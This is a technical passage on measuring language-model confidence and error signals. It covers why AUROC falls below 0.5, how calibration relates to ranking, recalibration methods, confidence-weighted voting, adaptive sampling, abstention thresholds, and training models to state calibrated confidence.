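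An AUROC also falls if researchers select errors for their high confidence. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that, on the science exam questions in SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.4608 for errors that Llama 3.1 8B repeated in every sample and 0.8820 for its other errors. The first number mostly follows from how the study defined the errors, although it looks like a reversal.

The researchers took the model's greedy answer, which uses the most likely token at every position. If it was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer, and inconsistent otherwise. Then they built two test sets, one for each kind of error, with equal numbers of errors and equal numbers of correct answers. The correct answers didn't have to be consistent.

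Samples that all mean the same thing have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. If every error in a test set has zero entropy, a correct answer can tie with an error but can never look more certain. The AUROC is then

AUROC = ½ × (share of correct answers with zero entropy)

The researchers selected only consistent errors, so every error has zero entropy and the AUROC can't exceed 0.5 for any model. If 90 percent of the correct answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.45. If the researchers had required the correct answers to be consistent too, every answer would have tied and the AUROC would have been exactly 0.5. Consistency can't identify these errors, but an AUROC below 0.5 here isn't evidence that consistent answers are generally more likely to be wrong.

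The definition of a self-consistent error doesn't rule out an AUROC above 0.5 in practice, because the study used ten samples to calculate semantic entropy and 15 to classify the errors. An error that looked consistent in one set of samples might show disagreement in another. Some versions of semantic entropy also use the probabilities of the sampled texts, so they can vary even when all the samples agree. Across four models and two datasets, the AUROC on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.3633 to 0.5427 and was below 0.5 in six of the eight cases.

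The same selection raises the result for inconsistent errors, since each has at least one sample that disagrees. Neither number measures how well semantic entropy works across all of a model's errors. If the errors were split evenly and both sets were compared with the same correct answers, the overall AUROC would be the average of the two, or 0.67.

Signals that were not used to select the errors provide better evidence. The average log probability had an AUROC between 0.457 and 0.633 on self-consistent errors, and was below 0.5 in two of the eight cases. The probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its answer was true had an AUROC between 0.529 and 0.750. A classifier that used activations from both the original model and a second model reached 0.81 to 0.93 when trained and tested on the same dataset. Using a different signal is therefore a better way to detect repeated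 errors than reversing an existing one.

The same problem arises whenever someone studies only errors with high agreement or high token probability. Choosing the errors with one set of samples and calculating the score from another reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because a model that repeats an answer in one set will usually repeat it in the other. Applying the same filter to correct answers makes the comparison fair.

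### When reversing a score is legitimate

If a reversal survives all these tests, it is a property of the model and the task, and using the score backwards can make sense. An AUROC below 0.5 is not enough reason by itself to reverse a score. As with Chi's scoring rule, choosing the better-looking direction after seeing the results inflates the AUROC of a useless score, raising its average from 0.5 to about 0.57 with 25 correct and 25 wrong answers.

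Developers should therefore choose a signal's direction on one set of questions and test it on another. The second set should include other benchmarks, because random halves of one benchmark contain the same mix of tasks. Cacioli used random halves to test a method for classifying models as having valid or invalid confidence signals. In all 1,000 splits, the models classified as valid on one half had a higher average AUROC on the other half than those classified as invalid. This shows that the classification isn't just noise, but it doesn't rule out a reversal caused by the mix of tasks, which would appear in both halves.

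In Althoubi's data, answer-token entropy had an AUROC below 0.5 on MATH500 for all four Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 models (0.389 to 0.478) and above 0.5 for all four Qwen3 configurations. The MATH500 results alone are a poor reason to reverse the signal for Gemma and Olmo. Averaged over five benchmarks, the Olmo models had the highest AUROCs of all, so reversing the signal would make it worse for them. The Gemma averages stayed below 0.5, but reversing the scores would raise them only to about 0.55, a small gain given the risk of getting the direction wrong on a new task.

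The negative coefficients for answer log probability in the Qwen3 reasoning modes do not justify reversing that signal when a system uses it alone.

Even a stable AUROC below 0.5 doesn't justify reversal if the relation between score and error rate is U-shaped, with errors most common at both ends. This could happen if low scores come from ordinary uncertainty and very high ones from loops. Suppose each range of scores below contains 100 answers:

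| Score | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 40 |
| Middle | 90 | 10 |
| High | 20 | 80 |

Reversing the score raises the AUROC from 0.32 to 0.68, but a system that kept only the top third of answers by the reversed score would keep the low group, where 60 percent are correct, and miss the middle group, where 90 percent are. Ranking the groups by their accuracy on separate data would put the middle group first, the low group second and the high group last, with an AUROC of 0.82. Neither the original score nor its reverse can produce that order. A plot of accuracy against the score would show that accuracy peaks in the middle, which the AUROC alone can't show.

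### What calibration rules out

A perfectly calibrated score can't have an AUROC below 0.5. To see why, draw two answers at random and suppose their scores are c and d, with c higher than d. Calibration means that the first is correct with probability c and the second with probability d. There are two ways for exactly one of them to be correct:

- The higher-scoring answer is correct and the other is wrong, with probability c(1 − d).
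- The lower-scoring answer is correct and the other is wrong, with probability d(1 − c).

If a score is calibrated, it equals the probability that the answer is correct. For two independently drawn answers with scores c and d, where c is higher, the probability that only the first is correct is c(1 − d), and the probability that only the second is correct is d(1 − c). The first probability is larger by c − d, so when a correct and an incorrect answer have different scores, the correct one is more likely to have the higher score. Tied pairs count half, so the AUROC is at least 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only if all the scores are the same. An AUROC below 0.5 therefore proves that a score is not calibrated, unless it is due to sampling error.

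The proof applies only to the set of answers on which the score is calibrated. A score can be calibrated over a whole benchmark and still rank wrong answers above correct ones within individual questions, where its values may not match the success rates.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee an AUROC of at least 0.5. Suppose 100 answers have a confidence of 0.78 and 82 of them are correct, while another 100 have a confidence of 0.82 and 78 are correct. The AUROC is 0.47 because the group with higher confidence has more errors. The ECE is only 0.04 if the two groups fall into separate bins. If they fall into the same bin, it is zero, because the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.80.

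The reversal can be much stronger when a model is almost always right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.97, all correct, and another 100 with confidence 0.99, of which 96 are correct. The ECE is only 0.03, but the AUROC is 0.245 because all four errors are in the higher-confidence group. Answer-token probabilities after reasoning are often this close to 1, so a developer who checked only the ECE could easily miss a reversed signal.

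### Recalibrating a reversed score

Recalibration converts a score into a probability by fitting a curve to answers whose correctness is known. Three common methods treat a reversed score differently. The table applies them to the example with confidences of 0.78 and 0.82:

| Method | 0.78 becomes | 0.82 becomes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
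| Isotonic regression | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Logistic fit | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Temperature scaling converts the confidence to log odds, divides by a positive number T and converts back. This never changes the order of the confidences, so the AUROC stays below 0.5. In this example, the best T is about 1.02, which changes the confidences too little to show in the table. This applies to scaling a finished confidence score, not to changing the temperature of the token probabilities used to compute it.

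Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. In a reversed score, accuracy falls as confidence rises, so the method can only merge the two groups and assign each the overall accuracy of 0.80. The result has an ECE of zero on the data used for fitting, but it no longer shows which answers are more likely to be wrong. ECE can therefore improve because isotonic regression has erased the signal. Some software can fit a falling curve if the user allows it.

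A logistic fit estimates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(αs + β))

where s is the score and the data determine α and β. If wrong answers tend to have higher scores, α usually comes out negative, and the fit reverses the score without any warning. Here α is −6.3. This is helpful if the reversal is real and stable, but harmful if it came from chance or from the mix of questions. Researchers should report the sign of α and check it on other data. None of the three methods can repair a U-shaped relation, because each produces a curve that only rises, only falls or stays flat.

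A fitted conversion also needs checking on every new model. Althoubi fitted a formula combining six signals on Gemma 3 models and applied it to Olmo 3. It ranked answers almost as well as a formula fitted on Olmo 3 itself (AUROC 0.837 versus 0.870), but its probabilities were badly calibrated (ECE 0.343 versus 0.097).

### A checklist for AUROCs below 0.5

These checks start with the cheapest, and each one removes an explanation that could mislead the next:

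1. **Test the code.** Run it on invented answers with a known order, and confirm that the AUROCs of the score and its negative add up to 1.
2. **Read the most confident errors.** Look for wrong answer keys, correct answers that the grader rejected, loops and unfinished traces.
3. **Measure the uncertainty.** Count the errors and the questions they come from, then resample whole questions. If the interval includes 0.5, treat the direction as unknown.
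4. **Compare answers to the same question.** With only one answer per question, compare answers within each benchmark and difficulty level instead.
5. **Separate the kinds of error.** Calculate the AUROC again without loops and truncated traces, and report those separately.
6. **Check how the errors were chosen.** If the selection used the signal or a close relative, apply the same filter to the correct answers.
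7. **Plot accuracy against the score.** If accuracy rises and then falls, don't reverse the score.
8. **Test the direction on new data.** Choose it on one set of questions, then confirm it on other questions and at least one other benchmark.
9. **Recalibrate last.** Use a method that can represent the confirmed direction, and check both AUROC and ECE on answers that played no part in the fit.

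## Using the signals to vote, abstain and allocate compute

Developers use error signals to choose among sampled answers, to decide how many answers to sample, and to withhold answers that are probably wrong. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee better decisions, because weighted votes also depend on how far apart the scores are, and abstention depends on the ranking near one threshold.

### Why a perfect ranking can lose a vote

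Weighted voting adds up the weights of the samples that gave each answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

vote = argmaxₐ Σ wᵢ · 1(aᵢ = a)

Here wᵢ is the weight of sample i, usually based on its confidence, and aᵢ is its answer. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five responses to one question. Four give the same wrong answer and score 1 each, and one gives the right answer and scores 2. The within-question AUROC is 1, but the wrong answer wins the vote by 4 to 2. If one of the wrong responses scored 2 and the right one scored 1, the AUROC would be 0.375 and the wrong answer would still win, by 5 to 1.

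A minority answer wins a weighted vote only if its average weight, divided by the majority's, is greater than the ratio of majority to minority votes. In a 5–3 split, the three correct responses need more than 1.67 times the average weight of the five wrong ones. Token probabilities after reasoning are often too similar for this. Weights of 0.99 and 0.95 have a ratio of 1.04, which can break a 4–4 tie but can't overturn a 4–3 majority.

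Taubenfeld and colleagues widen the differences between the weights by setting wᵢ = e^(cᵢ/T), where cᵢ is the confidence in sample i and T is a setting of the vote, separate from the sampling temperature. With T = 0.02, a sample with confidence 0.99 gets 7.4 times the weight of one with confidence 0.95, so three samples at 0.99 can outvote five at 0.95. With a very large T, the result is an ordinary majority vote. With T close to zero, the most confident sample decides the answer.

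### Whether weighting improves the vote

In 2025 tests of this method on four datasets and nine models without reasoning training, ten weighted responses were as accurate as 18.6 unweighted ones, or 46 percent fewer responses for the same accuracy. With five weighted responses, the reduction was 41 percent. These figures are for the best confidence score, the probability of the token "1" when the model rates its answer 0 or 1. Weighting by the average probability of the response's tokens gave reductions of 31 percent with ten responses and 22 percent with five.

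The gains in accuracy were much smaller, with the best score giving a relative increase of 1.1 percent at ten responses. The savings look large because extra samples improve a majority vote slowly, so a small gain in accuracy can replace many samples. Taubenfeld and colleagues also tuned T for each model and confidence score on a tenth of the questions.

Althoubi found almost no benefit from weighting votes in newer models. The test used eight samples per question and seven kinds of weight, one from each of six families of signals plus the six-signal formula. Across eight model configurations and five benchmarks, there were 280 combinations. None significantly outperformed plain majority voting after a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Even without the correction, only five had p-values below 0.05, and the smallest was 0.016.

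Weighted and plain voting agreed in 98.5 percent of the 65,576 comparisons. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3 percent of the time. If plain voting was right in the rest of those cases, weighting raised overall accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

The individual tests had little chance of detecting such a small gain. The two votes differed in 1,010 comparisons, an average of fewer than four per combination. To pass the corrected threshold, a sign test would need at least 13 changed answers in one combination, even if all of them were improvements. So the lack of significant results doesn't show that weighting has no effect. The small number of changed answers is better evidence that any effect is too small to matter with eight samples.

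Althoubi did not test larger samples or filtering, which removes low-confidence responses before the vote. Zhou and colleagues tested both, comparing filtering with rank-weighted voting on 256 responses per question from their five reasoning models. For filtering, they used DeepConf, a 2025 method that keeps a fixed share of the most confident traces and weights their votes by confidence. Their rank-weighted voting sorts the responses by certainty and gives more weight to the more certain ones.

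| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 78.71% |
| Single response with the highest self-certainty | 73.85% |
| DeepConf, least confident stretches of each trace, keep 10% | 77.51% |
| DeepConf, least confident stretches of each trace, keep 90% | 78.98% |
| DeepConf, end of each trace, keep 10% | 79.29% |
| DeepConf, end of each trace, keep 90% | 79.11% |
| Rank-weighted vote, self-certainty | 79.63% |
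| Rank-weighted vote, logit gap over the last 500 tokens | 79.71% |

Choosing the most confident response lost almost five percentage points because the scores are too weak to replace the vote. The effect of filtering ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.6, and rank weighting gained about one point.

The last method improved accuracy only for Qwen3-8B (by 1.0 points), Qwen3-32B (1.7) and Gemma 4-E4B (2.3). Over the last 1,000 tokens, these three models had within-question AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.68. Accuracy barely changed for Gemma 4-26B-A4B and GPT-OSS-20B, whose AUROCs were 0.53 and 0.58. Measuring within-question AUROC first could therefore help developers decide whether to try weighting.

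### Deciding how many answers to sample

Zhou and colleagues also use certainty to decide how many responses each question needs. Their method, Target-Aligned Certainty Scaling (TACS), takes advantage of the finding that opening tokens help to identify hard questions while closing tokens are better for comparing attempts. It works as follows:

1. Generate a complete trace and average the logit gap over its first 1,000 tokens.
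2. Count the trace toward a target of 32 if this average reaches a threshold chosen for the model.
3. Keep sampling until 32 traces have counted or the total reaches 256.
4. Rank all the traces that have a valid answer by their average logit gap over the last 500 tokens.
5. Give each trace a vote equal to its rank, so the least certain has a weight of 1.

Questions with uncertain openings therefore get more samples, and traces below the threshold still vote. Zhou and colleagues chose the thresholds on a separate set of competition problems and used the same ones on all three test sets. TACS raised average accuracy from 78.71 to 79.54 percent and used 82.4 percent fewer tokens than a majority vote over 256 responses. The next table shows the contributions of sampling and voting separately.

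| Sampling | Voting | Accuracy | Tokens relative to 256 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 responses | Majority | 78.71% | 100% |
| 256 responses | Weighted by late certainty | 79.71% | 100% |
| 32 responses | Majority | 78.27% | 12.5% |
| Set by early certainty | Majority | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| Set by early certainty | Weighted by late certainty | 79.54% | 17.6% |

Early certainty produced the savings but lowered accuracy by 0.27 points. Weighting the votes then added 1.10 points at no extra sampling cost.

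Sampling 256 responses instead of 32 takes eight times as much compute and raises majority-vote accuracy by only 0.44 points, so almost any method that samples less will look efficient beside the 256-response baseline. Most of the savings therefore don't depend on certainty. Compared with a fixed 32 responses, allocating compute by early certainty raised accuracy by 0.17 points and used 41 percent more tokens.

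The allocation rule also made no difference on many questions. The median number of traces was 32 for every model, so at least half of the runs stopped at the minimum. On both AIME sets, Qwen3-32B used 12.5 percent of the baseline's tokens, to three digits, so nearly every trace met the threshold.

A direct test of allocation would compare TACS with a fixed 32 or 45 responses, both with late-certainty weights. Weighting added about one point both with 256 responses and with early allocation. If it adds as much with a fixed 32 responses, accuracy would be around 79.3 percent at 12.5 percent of the baseline compute, leaving little room for early certainty to improve it.

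TACS did better than several other ways of saving tokens. A version of DeepConf that stops low-confidence traces before they finish used as many tokens as TACS but reached 76.89 percent accuracy. Adaptive-Consistency, which stops sampling once the answers agree strongly enough, reached 78.65 percent with 36.3 percent of the baseline tokens. That token figure is hard to reconcile with its reported average of 26 traces per question, about a tenth of the baseline's 256, because those traces would have to be more than three times as long as average.

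All of these results come from simulations that replay stored responses in 128 random orders. Replaying reduces the noise from sampling but not the noise from having only 30 questions in each AIME set. The simulations also measure compute in tokens, not time. Sampling until enough traces qualify can take longer than generating a fixed number in parallel, because the number needed isn't known in advance.

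### Choosing when to abstain

A system can abstain when its confidence is below a threshold and pass the question to a person or a stronger model. A risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate among the questions it answers (risk) changes with the share of questions it answers (coverage). Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk.

The six answers from the earlier explanation of AUROC give this curve:

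| Lowest score accepted | Is that answer correct? | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 17% | 0% |
| 0.8 | Yes | 33% | 0% |
| 0.7 | No | 50% | 33% |
| 0.6 | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| 0.4 | Yes | 83% | 20% |
| 0.3 | No | 100% | 33% |

One confident error raises the risk from zero to 33 percent. A developer who needs very low risk can therefore let the model answer only a third of the questions, even though the AUROC is 0.75. In the earlier GPT-4.1 results on GPQA-Diamond, accepting only high-agreement answers gave 77 percent coverage and 48 percent risk.

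### Alarms with few false positives

When errors are rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if its false-positive rate is low. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) measured how reasoning affects detectors that may flag at most 1 percent of harmless cases. It tested models that classify text as safe or unsafe, and models that check whether a set of documents supports an answer. The score was the probability of the label token, such as "Unsafe", either immediately or after reasoning.

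Reasoning generally improved accuracy, but when the false-positive rate was limited to 1 percent, it reduced the share of real problems that the models caught. For a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to detect unsafe text, that share fell from 40.0 to 13.8 percent. If 100 of 10,000 texts were unsafe, the model would raise 99 false alarms at this rate. It would also raise 40 correct alarms without reasoning but only about 14 with it, so the share of alarms that were correct would fall from 29 to 12 percent.

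The cause is the same saturation that affects answer tokens. In one example, the model assigned a safe text a 9 percent probability of being unsafe at the start of the reasoning and 99 percent at the end. When enough safe texts score that high, the threshold has to rise above their scores to limit false positives, and the classifier then misses most of the unsafe texts. AUROC can hide this because it covers every threshold. For Lynx-8B, a model that detects unsupported answers, reasoning raised AUROC but lowered recall at false-positive rates below 1 percent.

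Chegini and colleagues also compared the token scores of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with its stated confidence. The table gives the average share of unsafe texts caught at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

| Score | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label token | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Token scores did better than stated confidence in both modes, but reasoning almost eliminated the difference. Stated confidence caught nothing on several datasets, probably because the model used only a few different numbers. If 2 percent of safe texts have a stated confidence of 100, no threshold on that number can catch anything while keeping the false-positive rate at 1 percent. The average rank correlation between the two scores was above 0.8, so an overall measure of ranking would not have revealed the problem.

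Reasoning sometimes helped. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B caught 70.6 percent of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6 percent without it. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised this to 79.2 percent.

These models were classifying texts they were given, so the results are only indirect evidence about detecting a model's own errors. A direct test would measure how many wrong answers a token score catches while flagging at most 1 percent of the correct ones. It would need thousands of correct answers, because with 200 the threshold would depend on two or three of them.

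### Moving a threshold to another model

A threshold that works for one model may not work for another. The TACS thresholds for the average logit gap range from 10.0 for GPT-OSS-20B to 19.0 for Qwen3-8B. If a developer used 19.0 for GPT-OSS-20B, far fewer traces would qualify, and sampling would continue to the limit of 256 traces on many questions.

Converting scores into probabilities doesn't necessarily solve this. With Althoubi's six-signal formula, mentioned earlier, ranking transferred from Gemma 3 to Olmo 3 but calibration did not. The full results for three model families show that the outcome depends on the pair of families. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the ECE, on benchmarks that Althoubi didn't use to fit the formula.

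| Fitted on | Applied to Gemma 3 | Applied to Olmo 3 | Applied to Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.819 / 0.148 | 0.837 / 0.343 | 0.728 / 0.142 |
| Olmo 3 | 0.813 / 0.264 | 0.870 / 0.097 | 0.843 / 0.152 |
| Qwen3 | 0.806 / 0.189 | 0.864 / 0.097 | 0.843 / 0.099 |

The formula fitted on Qwen3 was as well calibrated on Olmo 3 as the one fitted on Olmo 3 itself. A rule that accepts answers with a predicted probability of at least 0.9 could have a very different error rate than intended if it used the formula fitted on Gemma 3.

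Trace length may explain part of the failure. The Gemma models averaged fewer than 900 tokens per response, while the Olmo models averaged 7,600 to 9,400. The Gemma formulas give longer traces lower confidence, so they could lower nearly all of Olmo's predictions together, which would preserve most of the ranking but ruin the calibration. Refitting the formulas without trace length would test this.

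### Recalibrating without correct answers

Recalibration usually requires graded answers, which are often unavailable for the questions a system will face. Zollo and colleagues' method, Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC), uses agreement between two responses instead. The model answers each question in an ungraded set twice, and the method records the token score of the first response and whether the second gives the same answer.

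A single match or mismatch contains little information about one question, but the average over many questions is useful. Let B be 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, and let S be the probability that a new response would match the first. Then, for responses with token score U,

E[B | U] = E[S | U]

If 70 of 100 responses with similar token scores match a second response to the same question, the estimated agreement for that score is 0.70. Isotonic regression then fits a curve to these matches. Once the curve is fitted, the system generates only one response to each new question and reads its confidence from the curve.

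The averages below cover the same 36 combinations of model and dataset as Zollo and colleagues' earlier results.

| Confidence score | Responses per question in use | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 1 | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probability after BASC | 1 | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Classifier trained on agreement, then BASC | 1 | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
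| Agreement with 100 other samples | 101 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

BASC cut the ECE of token probabilities by almost two thirds but didn't improve their ranking, because isotonic regression can't reorder scores. The recalibrated token probability had a lower ECE than agreement over 100 samples, although agreement was much better at finding errors. Zollo and colleagues improved the ranking from one response by training a classifier to predict agreement from the model's activations, which raised the AUROC to 0.708.

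They also prove that calibration error relative to agreement shrinks toward zero as the number of questions n grows, at a rate of n^(−1/6) · √(ln n). With the 400 questions in their experiments, this expression equals 0.90 before multiplying by an unknown constant, so the guarantee has little practical use at that size. It also covers agreement, not correctness, so if a model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, BASC will assign that answer high confidence. Reasoning may make this worse where it makes wrong answers more alike.

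Recalibration can also fail on new kinds of questions. When Zollo and colleagues fitted the curve on one mathematics dataset and applied it to another, the average ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the original token probabilities. The classifier version had an average ECE of 0.095, slightly better than the original.

### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

CalibSFT, a method that Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, changes the confidence that a model states. It prepares the model for reinforcement learning that rewards both accuracy and calibration. One such reward is

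R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. With a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81.

This reward can teach the model only about confidence values that it states. In the three models that Wang, Luo and colleagues examined, fewer than 5 percent of responses had a confidence below 0.5. They show that the training update for each value is proportional to how often the model states it, so the model is slow to learn to use rare low values even when they would earn a better reward.

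CalibSFT first samples 50 responses to each training question and calculates the success rate q. It then replaces the confidence in each response with a target:

target = 0.5q + 0.5z

If the model solves a question 60 percent of the time, the target is 0.8 for correct responses and 0.3 for wrong ones, so the average target is still 0.6. Because 61 percent of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, the method samples equally from every target value so that the model trains on the full range. The model learns the confidence from all of these responses, but learns the reasoning and answer only from correct ones.

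The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight general ones. RLCR is the reinforcement learning method that uses the reward above.

| Training | Mathematics, AUROC | Mathematics, ECE | General, AUROC | General, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
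| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

On general questions, CalibSFT alone nearly halved the ECE but made the ranking worse. Adding reinforcement learning reversed the decline in ranking, and starting from CalibSFT improved both ECE and ranking for all five reinforcement learning methods tested.

These figures measure the model's stated confidence, not its token probabilities. Wang, Luo and colleagues report that CalibSFT also improved calibration when they took confidence from token probabilities or from agreement between samples. BASC's results for token probabilities show that calibration can improve without any gain in ranking.
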